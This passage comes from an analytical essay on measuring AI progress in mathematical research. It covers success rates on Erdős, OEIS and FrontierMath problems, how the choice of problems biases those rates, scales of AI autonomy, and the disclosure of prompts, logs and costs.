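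Sawhney and Sellke (2025), who did the work, described it more carefully in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. They list the ten under previously published solutions, along with ten other problems on which the model found partial progress in the literature. None of these results counts as solving an open problem. At the end of that month the site had 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. Sawhney and Sellke point out that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that had already been solved, so a good search tool is valuable.

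### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more systematic attempt. Google DeepMind gave its research agent, Aletheia, 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Aletheia drafts a solution and revises it until the solution passes its own checker or it runs out of attempts. Experts could clearly grade 200 of the answers. They judged 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct as written but relied on a reading of the question that Erdős can't have meant, often a trivial one. The remaining 13 correctly solved the intended problem, so the experts had to read about fifteen answers to find each of these.

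*From Solvers to Research* lists eight of the 13 as already in the literature and five as seemingly new. Feng and colleagues count only four autonomous solutions. They exclude problem 397, which Erdős posed in 1980, because it is nearly identical to a question on a 2012 exam for choosing China's olympiad team. They rate the novelty of three of the four solutions as negligible and the novelty of the fourth, to problem 1051, as minor, though it led to a more general theorem and a research paper.

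The same run therefore has three very different success rates, depending on what is counted. Counting every technically correct answer gives 63 out of 700, or 9%. Counting only those that addressed the intended question gives 1.9%, and counting only new solutions gives 0.6%. Only the last figure bears on research mathematics. It may slightly understate what Aletheia could do, since its checker may have rejected some good answers.

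These successes are also weak evidence that the problems were hard. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the Erdős problems that AI solved around January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. Problem 728, for example, really was open, but it was minor and was solved with known methods. A problem can stay open for decades because it is hard or because hardly anyone has tried it, and an "open" label on a website doesn't show which is the case.

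### How the choice of problems changes the rate

Google DeepMind's later system, AlphaProof Nexus, searches for proofs in a formal language, so a computer can reject the wrong ones. According to an abstract quoted on backlist, a site that collects links, the system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

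*OEIS Open* (2026) started with 2,649 OEIS conjectures and used Gemini to select 500 that were nontrivial, interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. This is a sensible way to spend a budget, but it raises the success rate. If none of the discarded conjectures would have been resolved, the rate for the whole collection would be 1.7%. Most of the conjectures had probably attracted little attention. In the paper's benchmark, one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and 47% concern sequences whose entries list no links or references.

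*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, instead tested AI systems on problems chosen for their interest and difficulty. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. Five systems each had a budget of $300 per problem and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none. Astra's attempts would have cost at most $20,400 (68 × $300), or about $10,000 per solution.

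Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says this selection is highly subjective, but argues that even a coarse sorting by one expert is much better than treating all Erdős problems alike, which seems right. Bloom estimated that AI, including private models, had solved only three to five problems of this calibre by August, so two more in a single run is a respectable result. The Lean requirement also makes the test harder, because a system that finds a proof still has to formalize it. With two successes out of 68, however, the true rate for such problems could be from under 1% to about 10%.

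### Epoch AI's list of open problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems is Epoch AI's broader attempt to supply what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls a "denominator" for AI results in mathematics. Epoch released a pilot early in 2026 and had 50 problems by the end of July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik decides whether they are notable enough. The board sorts them into four tiers:

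- Moderately Interesting: at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- Solid Result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical paper solved something like this.
- Major Advance: a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution.
- Breakthrough: a typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be one of the year's best results.

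Grading the problems beforehand guards against hindsight. When the editors hesitated between tiers, they chose the lower one.

Every problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks its answer. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments. Trial and error is hopeless, because there are $2^{446{,}224}$ ways to fill in the grid.

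Verifiers make it easy to test every new model, but they restrict the list to problems whose solution is a definite object or algorithm. The list therefore mostly leaves out proofs that something is always true, which make up much of mathematics. Epoch AI acknowledges this bias and says that AI may be especially good at the kind of problem the list includes. Some of the objects may also not exist. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could confirm, so even a perfect AI might score only 60% to 90%.

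### What AI has solved on Epoch's list

The first problem solved was about hypergraphs, which are like graphs except that an edge can join more than two points. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* explains that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published it as a conjecture in 2019 and had failed to prove it several times since. Brian thought the solution deserved publication in a specialist journal. On 31 July, Epoch removed the problem from the list because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough.

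Epoch's guidance says it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after a solution appears, and this decision went further. The editors may well have been right about the problem. But if they drop problems after AI solves them, the list will understate what AI has done, just as a company's selected successes overstate it.

Two more problems were solved in August. One was the Hadamard matrix, which a researcher from Anthropic credited to three people and Claude. The other was a case of the inverse Galois problem, which asks for a polynomial whose roots have a prescribed group of symmetries, here the group $M_{23}$, which has about ten million elements. The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page first attributed the matrix provisionally to AI. It attributed $M_{23}$ to humans, because one of its solvers said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In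 September Epoch added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It recommended counting these as AI solutions if an analysis has only two categories, which could change the score without any new solutions.

In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI hadn't solved anything in the two hardest tiers of the list. This probably reflected the choice of problems more than AI's limits, since the unit distance disproof had already appeared in May and that problem was not on the list.

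Epoch's list also works less well as a denominator than its designers intended. Epoch retires problems that AI solves, removes those that humans solve, and doesn't publish percentage scores for AI systems. Its website stopped showing failed attempts on 27 June. Epoch does disclose its budget, which at the July launch was four runs per problem, each with up to a million tokens of output. Anyone can buy the verifiers, but at that point only OpenAI had done so. A company with a verifier can test as many guesses as it likes in private and announce only the one that works.

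### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

By far the largest run so far is OpenAI's. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) attributes the number of problems attempted, about 4,000, to OpenAI. The share with a result is therefore

$$\frac{372}{4000}=9.3\%.$$

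Some of these are partial. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. This gives about 234 full solutions, and a full hit rate of

$$0.63\times9.3\%\approx5.9\%.$$

Even this figure depends on the wording of the question. The release contains a full proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is also a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Two other results together prove the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer formula, the subject of another Millennium Prize Problem, for almost all members of certain families of elliptic curves. This would count as a full solution if the listed problem covered almost all members of those families, but as a special case if it covered every elliptic curve.

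Estimates of the share with Lean proofs also vary. Leech and colleagues put it at 42%, counting only results with a complete Lean proof. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), puts it at about 60%, counting results with any formalization. The 42% figure corresponds to about 156 problems, or 3.9% of those attempted. This is a cautious minimum for problems with a complete machine-checked result, though some of these results may be special cases.

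OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, after someone found a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen more needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Removing three solutions barely changes the success rate, but the episode shows that the results aren't independent. The release also contains a 62-page paper on the famous question of whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the release, so a mistake in either would invalidate it too.

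OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with short summaries of the model's attempts at those ten, so outsiders can't see what the model was given for most of them. A prompt that only states a conjecture is a much harder test than one that suggests looking for a counterexample or names a promising method. OpenAI also says that the quasi-Riemann proof, the most famous result in the release, did not come from its standard procedure, so it should be left out of the hit rate.

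### Was 9% a good score?

Leech and colleagues call 372 results from 4,000 problems "insanely impressive", but note that the rate is well below the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two percentages can't show whether the model got better or worse, because a shorter list of more promising problems or more computing could easily raise the rate. OpenAI had previously used swarms of 10,000 agents, whereas the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each.

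Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failure cost as much as a success, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. The bet between Litt and Besiroglu allowed $100,000 for one paper.

The five runs look like this side by side:

| System and problems | Who chose the problems | Attempted | Solved | Hit rate |
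|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | Bloom's site | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | Bloom's site, if formalized | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS | Gemini, partly for suitability | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom, for interest and difficulty | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | OpenAI | About 4,000 | About 234 | 5.9% |

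The rates in the last column are not a fair ranking of the systems, because their problems were selected differently. For the system with the highest rate, another AI picked the problems, partly because they looked suitable. GPT-6 Astra's 2.9% is probably a greater achievement than AlphaProof Nexus's 8.9%, because Bloom had tried to leave easy problems out of GPT-6 Astra's list.

OpenAI's 5.9% is harder to interpret. Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 as major open problems, and the results include 90 of the "top 500" on a list by ProofAtlas, a website that tracks open problems. If the model attempted all 500, it got a result on 18% of them, about twice the rate at which it got results overall. So OpenAI's total doesn't come only from obscure problems. A list of the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model got no result would help outsiders judge the rest of the set.

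### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

Outsiders can make their own lists instead of relying on a company's. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It found that people and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

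djbinder measured how much of the best-known open mathematics has been settled. Selective announcements can't inflate this figure, since every unsolved problem on the list still counts. It is not a success rate per attempt, because nobody knows how many attempts the companies and mathematicians made or what they spent. Some of the solutions came from humans with heavy AI assistance.

Ranking by mentions has its own bias towards problems with well-known names in fields that publish a lot. A conjecture that thousands of papers assume, such as the Riemann hypothesis, will rank high whether or not it is unusually hard. But mathematicians wrote most of those papers without intending to test AI, so it is hard to argue that the ranking favours AI.

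djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures both fell this way, and a search for one object can suit a computer better than a general proof. Among the top 300 problems, however, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's release, 78 out of 372, or 21%.

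These figures are good evidence that AI can also prove general theorems, but they don't rule out that it is especially good at finding counterexamples. Suppose a list contains 90 true conjectures and 10 false ones, and an AI proves 8 of the true ones and refutes 2 of the false ones. Counterexamples make up only a fifth of its results, but it has resolved 20% of the false conjectures and 9% of the true ones. The comparison with humans partly addresses this, since they worked on much the same problems. It is less convincing because the human results come from earlier years, when the list still included problems that have since been solved.

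### Who decides what is important, and what is open?

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to judge importance by comparing problems two at a time, and a statistical model then combines the comparisons into one ranking. This method is inexpensive and covers every field, but the site states that the result is not an expert consensus. Using the ranking to measure an OpenAI model's success is also slightly awkward, because OpenAI's models are among the judges and have as much weight as any others. Human experts also disagree about which problems are important. Epoch AI quotes Bloom as expecting every mathematician to look at some entries on its list and wonder "why on earth did they include that?"

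The status of a problem may be just as uncertain. ProofAtlas labels 243 of its 500 entries as open with some cases solved, so for almost half the list, someone could prove another partial result without settling the question. Only 148 entries have a dated note on their status. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection, dropped a problem in group theory because the answer was already in the literature. It also rejected Vaught's conjecture, a well-known question in logic, because the formal version available followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra assumption about infinite sets. An AI could have solved that version without addressing the real problem, much as Aletheia did with 50 of its Erdős answers.

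Counts of successes in published papers have these problems too, and they also partly measure which lists of problems are popular. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examines 50 records of open problems from papers on AI-assisted mathematics, and 14 of them are explicitly Erdős problems. That is more than a quarter of the records, a larger share than Erdős's share of all open questions in mathematics. Researchers try his problems so often partly because Bloom's site makes them easy to find.

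Lists of open problems also become less useful as they are solved. In September Tao warned that AI is using up good open problems in a non-renewable way. Anyone can invent more questions, such as asking for a very distant digit of pi, but very few are worth answering. He compared this to running short of drinking water beside an ocean. Success rates on the same list also become hard to compare, because the remaining problems are harder. If a company's model solves the 6% of a list it finds easiest, and the company's next attempt solves only 3% of the rest, the model used the second time could still be much better.

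## How much of the research the AI does on its own

A hit rate measures how often a system solves the problems people give it, not how much people contributed to each solution. A research project has several steps, and people can do most of the work at one step and none at the next. It therefore makes more sense to measure how autonomous the system was than to call a result autonomous or not, as announcements tend to do.

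### Help that leaves no trace

A paper contains a theorem and a proof. People can help at every step of the project without leaving any sign of it in the paper:

1. Choosing the question. Someone who has used these models a lot can guess which problems suit them. Feng and colleagues, who built Aletheia, write that successes are rare and that this kind of intuition may be important for finding them.
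2. Finding the approach. A prompt can tell the model to look for a counterexample or to borrow methods from another field. The proof would read the same if the model had thought of this itself.
3. Proving. A person can point out a false lemma halfway through, or tell the model which of its unfinished attempts to continue, as OpenAI's staff sometimes did in the first round of First Proof.
4. Checking. Mathematicians spent weeks sorting the 212 answers that Aletheia returned in its Erdős run. Anyone who sees only the 13 good ones will think the system is far more reliable than it was.
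5. Writing. Mathematicians wrote the final version of every Aletheia paper. Someone who rewrites an argument can fill a gap without mentioning it, or even without noticing.
6. Deciding what to publish. A company can release only its successes.

Timothy Gowers's measure of difficulty, the length of the hints an expert would need, suggests a way to measure help too. Suppose there are $N$ equally promising approaches and a person tells the model which one works. The hint is worth

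$$k=\log_2 N$$

bits. Without it, the model would have to try about half of the approaches on average. Telling the model whether to prove or refute a conjecture is worth 1 bit, and naming the right approach out of a thousand is worth about 10. Selection afterwards counts as well. A person who picks the one correct proof out of a thousand drafts also supplies about 10 bits, without typing any mathematics. These figures can only be rough, because real approaches are never equally promising, but they show why a short remark from an expert can matter more than pages of general instructions.

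### Four scales that disagree

Feng and colleagues borrowed the idea of numbered levels from self-driving cars. They rate each result twice, once for autonomy and once for significance. The autonomy rating has three levels:

- H, primarily human: people produced the core mathematics. The AI did minor work, such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs that the authors could have written themselves.
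- C, collaboration: people and AI both contributed something essential.
- A, essentially autonomous: the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention. People may still pose the question and write the paper.

The significance rating ignores how anyone found the result:

- 0, negligible novelty: suitable for an olympiad or as an exercise for doctoral students.
- 1, minor novelty: new, but not enough for a research paper.
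- 2, publication grade: publishable in a reputable research journal.
- 3, major advance: publishable in one of the five top general journals, which include the *Annals*.
- 4, landmark breakthrough: of importance to a whole generation, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Rating autonomy and significance separately is better than using a single rating because a system can work alone and still produce little of interest. In *OEIS Open*, language models with a few simple tools resolved 147 of 492 open conjectures about whole-number sequences, at up to $50 per attempt. Nobody helped with the proofs, so these results belong at level A, but most would probably rate 0 or 1 for significance.

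The boundary between H and C is less clear. For a paper on algorithms, Aletheia found a better bound than any of the mathematicians who had worked on the question, and the paper uses Aletheia's argument. Feng and colleagues still rate the paper H, because the AI's part was small and the paper's authors could have supplied it themselves. They may be right that the part was small, but the mathematicians' weaker bounds cast some doubt on whether the authors could have supplied it.

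Three other scales rate how the research is done rather than its result. One is in *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers. Ross King, who built robots that run biology experiments, proposes six levels in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). His levels are meant for experimental science, but in mathematics a proof attempt or a computer search can take the place of an experiment. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five levels, based on who controls, carries out, checks and answers for the work.

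| Level | Zimmer and colleagues | King | *AutoResearch AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Classical: no AI | No autonomy: the AI does only the calculations and searches that people request | People do and check everything |
| 1 | Consultant: a chatbot answers specific questions | Task: the AI does one bounded task | People lead, and the AI helps with searching, drafting and brainstorming |
| 2 | Typist: the AI writes code or text but doesn't run it | Workflow: the AI links several tasks, but people repeatedly select and approve | The AI carries out substantial work, and people verify it |
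| 3 | Collaborator: the AI completes each task, then waits for the next | Closed loop: the AI chooses experiments and learns from them within a fixed question | The AI leads, and people supervise and handle exceptions |
| 4 | Research associate: the AI follows a research plan for hours or days while a person steers and audits | Research programme: the AI sets its own subsidiary questions within a broad field | The AI completes ordinary research without needing people |
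| 5 | (none) | Open-ended: the AI identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | (none) |

"Level 4" therefore means very different things on different scales. At level 4 on Zimmer and colleagues' scale, a person brings an idea and a plan, reviews the work from time to time and verifies the results at the end. King would probably call this level 3, since the question is fixed, and *AutoResearch AI* would call it level 2, since a person still does the verifying. Zimmer and colleagues don't believe that mathematical research is fully automatable, which may be why their scale stops at level 4.

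The scales also differ on who has to choose the question. Feng and colleagues allow a person to pose it even at level A, whereas on King's scale, choosing questions separates the top two levels from the rest. This seems the more important difference, because a system could prove every statement people give it without ever starting a research project.

*AutoResearch AI*, a survey from May 2026, puts the most weight on verification. It concluded that no system had fully reached its level 3, because people still had to check the output. Lean can do much of that checking in mathematics, so AI could reach level 3 there well before it does in biology. Someone would still have to decide whether a verified theorem was worthwhile.

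A single level can also hide large differences between tasks. The nine main developers of an AI model for mathematics rated how far AI agents had taken over 11 kinds of task in building and improving AI systems. The team's ratings ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-level scale across the tasks, and *ZGCM-1* (2026) concludes that autonomy is better described task by task. The same is true in mathematics, where Aletheia would score high for proving and close to zero for choosing the question.

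### Aletheia and the eigenweights paper: A2

Aletheia is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. Feng and colleagues found that the model catches more of its own mistakes when a separate step checks the final answer without the reasoning that produced it. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Aletheia often reports that it has no solution, which saves people a lot of reading. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions, and more than 82% of those answers were right. Its citations were less reliable. The model tended to invent papers until it was given web search and trained to use it, after which it mostly cited real papers, but sometimes for results they didn't contain.

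Aletheia's main autonomous result is about eigenweights, constants that Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had come across in a formula from arithmetic geometry that involves relatives of the zeta function. They had calculated some but didn't know how to find all of them. In an internal Google test, an earlier model solved one family whose answer they already knew, and they preferred its solution to their own. Feng's team then gave Aletheia the general problem as three questions, one for each of three types of symmetry groups (A, C and D). Aletheia answered all three correctly, using methods from algebraic combinatorics that the three mathematicians didn't know well. Deep Think alone failed all three with about the same amount of computing, so the checking loop probably helped.

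Feng and colleagues rate the paper A2, which seems fair. They published the prompts and outputs, and in their summary a person asks three questions and Aletheia returns three complete solutions. Splitting the problem by type is a mathematical decision, but an obvious one for a specialist. The rating would be more convincing from someone else, because Feng helped pose the question, wrote the paper and helped lead the Aletheia project. On King's scale, the same work would be only level 1, a single bounded task.

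The rating also doesn't measure how often this happens. The eigenweights paper came from tests on many research problems, and Aletheia made no progress by itself on most of them.

### A proof from one prompt: A3

In February, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to level 3. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture probably reached that level in May, if Gowers is right that the *Annals* should have accepted it. A better-documented case followed in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture.

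The conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, was that every graph without a bridge has a cycle double cover. A bridge is an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the graph. A cycle is a route along edges that returns to its starting point without repeating any other vertex, and a cycle double cover is a collection of cycles that uses every edge exactly twice. For example, the outlines of a cube's six faces form a cycle double cover, because each edge borders exactly two faces.

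OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* gives the full prompt, which defines the terms and asks the model to resolve the conjecture completely. This part is headed "Current task statement", which suggests that OpenAI used the same template for other problems. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt also told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel, not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland described most of the prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in enough effort. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the proof took just under an hour.

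This result belongs at level A, since general instructions to work hard contain very little mathematics. Level 3 is a reasonable guess for its significance, because many prominent mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture. But the proof mostly combines methods that people had already tried, and Thomas Bloom criticized its lack of citations. Autonomy here means only that nobody helped during the run, so the model may still have relied heavily on what earlier mathematicians had written.

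Sometimes the best evidence that an AI worked on its own is that its user lacked the expertise to help. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, solved an Erdős problem with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. Price could still choose which problem to try and which answer to post, but he is unlikely to have given the model a key lemma.

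### The Riemann proof: C4

The Riemann proof is clearly level 4 for significance, but people disagree about how much of it the AI did on its own. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months, and that current AI could not have succeeded without him. Alpöge writes in his own note that he chose the starting ideas and the setting, which supports the claim that he guided the work.

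The note also attributes a very large share of the work to Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and says he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge can't have supplied mathematics he doesn't yet understand, which rules out level H. Level A doesn't fit either, because choosing the setting was a real mathematical contribution. That leaves level C, although C would also cover a proof in which Claude had supplied one useful lemma.

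It is harder to judge whether Claude could have done it alone. The closest thing to a test came in August, when an Anthropic employee asked an earlier Claude model to tackle the Riemann hypothesis with almost no mathematical help, and it failed. This supports Marcus a little, but that model worked for only a couple of days and didn't have the OpenAI result of 6 October that begins Alpöge's timeline. A fairer test would take the model Alpöge used and give it everything in print by that date and a comparable computing budget, but none of his guidance.

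### Months of work without help

A more demanding milestone is sustained autonomous research, roughly King's level 4. A system would start from a broad question and work for months, choosing its own subproblems and proving results that build on one another. People would supply computing power but no mathematics. Specialists could then judge the results as a body of work, much as examiners judge a doctoral thesis.

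No documented run comes close to this yet. The table includes Pharos and Danus, two of the agents described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Both imitate a research group.

| Run | Length | What the AI worked on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, cycle double cover | Just under an hour | An open conjecture |
| Pharos with GPT-6 Astra | 20 hours | A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, already a theorem |
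| Zimmer and colleagues' longest session | More than 20 hours | Experiments that followed a researcher's plan |
| Claude, zeros of the zeta function | A day and a half, after an earlier failed session | The Riemann hypothesis, then a related problem |
| Danus with GPT-5.5 | About 5 days | A research problem about matroids |
| Claude, Fermat's Last Theorem | About 11 days | Formalizing a known theorem |

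The longest of these runs, described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, began on 7 August, lasted eleven days and involved tens of thousands of smaller theorems. Keeping such a large structure consistent for that long is impressive, but the run shows less independence than its length might suggest. Mathematicians had published the proof in the 1990s, so Claude could follow an existing route and didn't have to decide which direction was worth pursuing.

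The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. It couldn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie on the predicted line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. It had combined several earlier lines of research, and its agents downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result.

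This result belongs at level A, with a significance of 2 or perhaps 3. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "believe in yourself", and contained almost no mathematics, but he made the important decision to continue after 650 failures. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude get past its early skepticism. Claude also moved to a subproblem that nobody had assigned, which the milestone requires, although it may have settled for what it could prove.

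Hours and days are a poor measure of how much work the AI does in these runs. Sixty agents working for 36 hours would put in up to 2,160 agent-hours, about as much as a person works in a year. But a screenshot in Zimmer and colleagues' guide shows an agent more than eight and a half hours into a session with only about 39,300 tokens on its counter. It was mostly waiting for other programs to finish. A large total also doesn't show that the work was sustained, since it can be spread over thousands of separate problems, as in OpenAI's October run.

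A better measure is how many steps in a row the system took, each depending on the one before, without a person choosing the direction. Danus is designed for long chains of such steps. Its agents share a network of verified facts that records which facts depend on which. But these records don't show when to abandon an idea. Zimmer and colleagues warn that their agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan lacks detail. That wastes a day in a one-day session, but it could ruin a six-month project.

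### Prompts, logs, costs and failures

Nobody can judge autonomy from a proof alone. Lean checks the steps of a proof but doesn't record who thought of them. Personal accounts are useful, but Feng and colleagues point out that people have reasons to exaggerate AI's part. AI companies want to advertise their systems, and mathematicians get more attention if they say AI did most of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, therefore marks any autonomy level that a system's developers have claimed without an outside check.

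The prompts show what people told the model at the start. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* instructs a model to keep trying and not to search the web, and neither instruction gives mathematical help. But according to the instructions, the model will also receive "mathematical context relevant to the conjecture", which could be anything from a few definitions to the main idea of a proof. The model also receives its own earlier attempts, and it could search the web during the first one. A reader would need the complete input for every attempt to know how much help the model had.

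Logs let people check afterwards how a result was produced. When Aletheia solved Erdős problems that turned out to have published solutions, Feng and colleagues searched its reasoning to check that it hadn't copied them. Outsiders need the same access. For its ten results in August, OpenAI released a document in which the model reconstructs how it reached each proof. The reconstruction is based on reasoning that the company hasn't published, as Willison notes. It may help readers follow the mathematics, but they can't check it against the original reasoning, and it may leave out mistakes that a person corrected.

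Cost matters because spending more on computing can replace human help. If a hint worth 10 bits lets a model solve a problem for $1,000, the model might need up to about $1 million to solve it without the hint. Only the run without the hint is autonomous, even though both produce the same proof. *OEIS Open* sets a good example by reporting its budget along with its success rate. With a budget of $200 per attempt, the best model resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 conjectures.

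The number of failed runs shows how much selection took place. An expert who reads a thousand failed attempts to find one success has done a large part of the research, but if Lean rejects the failures automatically, the system has done that work itself. Readers can't tell which happened unless they know how many attempts there were and whether a person or Lean sorted them.

Other people can also use the prompts to repeat the run. This is the most convincing test because the person who got the original result isn't involved. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved the first problem on Epoch AI's list, Epoch published the full conversation and tried other models in a standard setup. Three of them also solved the problem at least some of the time, so the solution didn't depend on one user's skill at steering a conversation.

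Feng and colleagues suggest that results at levels C and A should come with at least the most important prompts and outputs, those that contain the essential new insights. This standard is probably too weak, because the people making the claim would decide which messages were important, and a crucial hint can look like a casual remark. It would be better to publish every message a person sent, along with the cost and the number of attempts. The complete record can be enormous. Claude produced 31 million tokens in its August sessions, though Anthropic has released detailed transcripts. But the human side is usually short, and a company could release it without revealing much about how its model works.

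## New concepts, new questions and human understanding

In most results so far, people supplied the statement and AI proved or refuted it. Some mathematicians think this leaves out the most important part of research. They would be more impressed by an AI that invented a useful concept, asked a question worth years of work, or helped people understand something that had puzzled them. These milestones are harder to specify than a proof, but most can have a judge, a time limit and a criterion for failure.

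### Thurston's question and Riehl's tests

In a 1994 essay, the American mathematician William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. One of his examples was the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. He thought it arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

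Riehl built a series of tests on Thurston's question. He had described mathematicians as the humans who advance this understanding, and she left out "humans" so that a machine could qualify. A machine can pass some of the tests and fail others, since she expects machines to have uneven strengths, as people do. Four of the tests require more than a proof of a given statement:

- Collaborator test: contribute an idea that is interesting and not common knowledge to a paper that people write and a reputable journal accepts. The co-authors and the journal's editors judge it.
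- Original theorem test: come up with both a theorem and its proof. Proof-checking software, the maintainers of the formal library, and a journal's referees and editors judge the result.
- Original definition test: come up with a definition, and formalize examples of it and theorems about it. The judges are the same as for an original theorem.
- Communication test: identify the main step of a proof and, in a harder version, convey its ideas to an expert. The judge is the proof's author or someone who has written a textbook on the subject.

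AI has probably passed the collaborator test, if Axiom Math is right that leading journals have accepted articles containing its system's proofs. The definition test would be too easy if only software checked the results. An AI could call a number "blue" if it is divisible by 7 and ends in 3, give 63 as an example, and prove that there are infinitely many blue numbers. Lean would accept the definition, example and proof, so the referees have to decide whether the concept matters. Riehl's harder version requires an interesting conceptual advance with non-trivial applications.

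Finding a good definition can be most of the achievement. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls his second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove" and writes that the proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. A test that gave an AI those preliminaries and asked for the proof would leave out most of what he did.

### Hairer's new idea and Williams's interesting question

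Martin Hairer, the Fields Medallist on the First Proof team, has doubted AI's originality since at least 2025. In an interview that year, Nazarbayev University's *Martin Hairer at ISAAC 2025*, he said that AI looks for the most plausible answer based on its data and "does not create new ideas". In a later New York Times interview, reprinted in The Star as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, he said he hadn't seen any plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". EPFL's *Professor Martin Hairer on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematical Research* dates that interview to 7 February 2026.

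The second version makes a better milestone because one convincing example would satisfy it. The first is a claim about how AI works, and someone who believes it can dismiss any apparent new idea as a rearrangement of old ones.

In the same interview, Lauren Williams divided research into coming up with a big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller questions, and answering those. First Proof tested only the last part because it is the easiest to measure. As an example of a bad question, she told Johnson in June that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but the answer probably wouldn't interest anyone.

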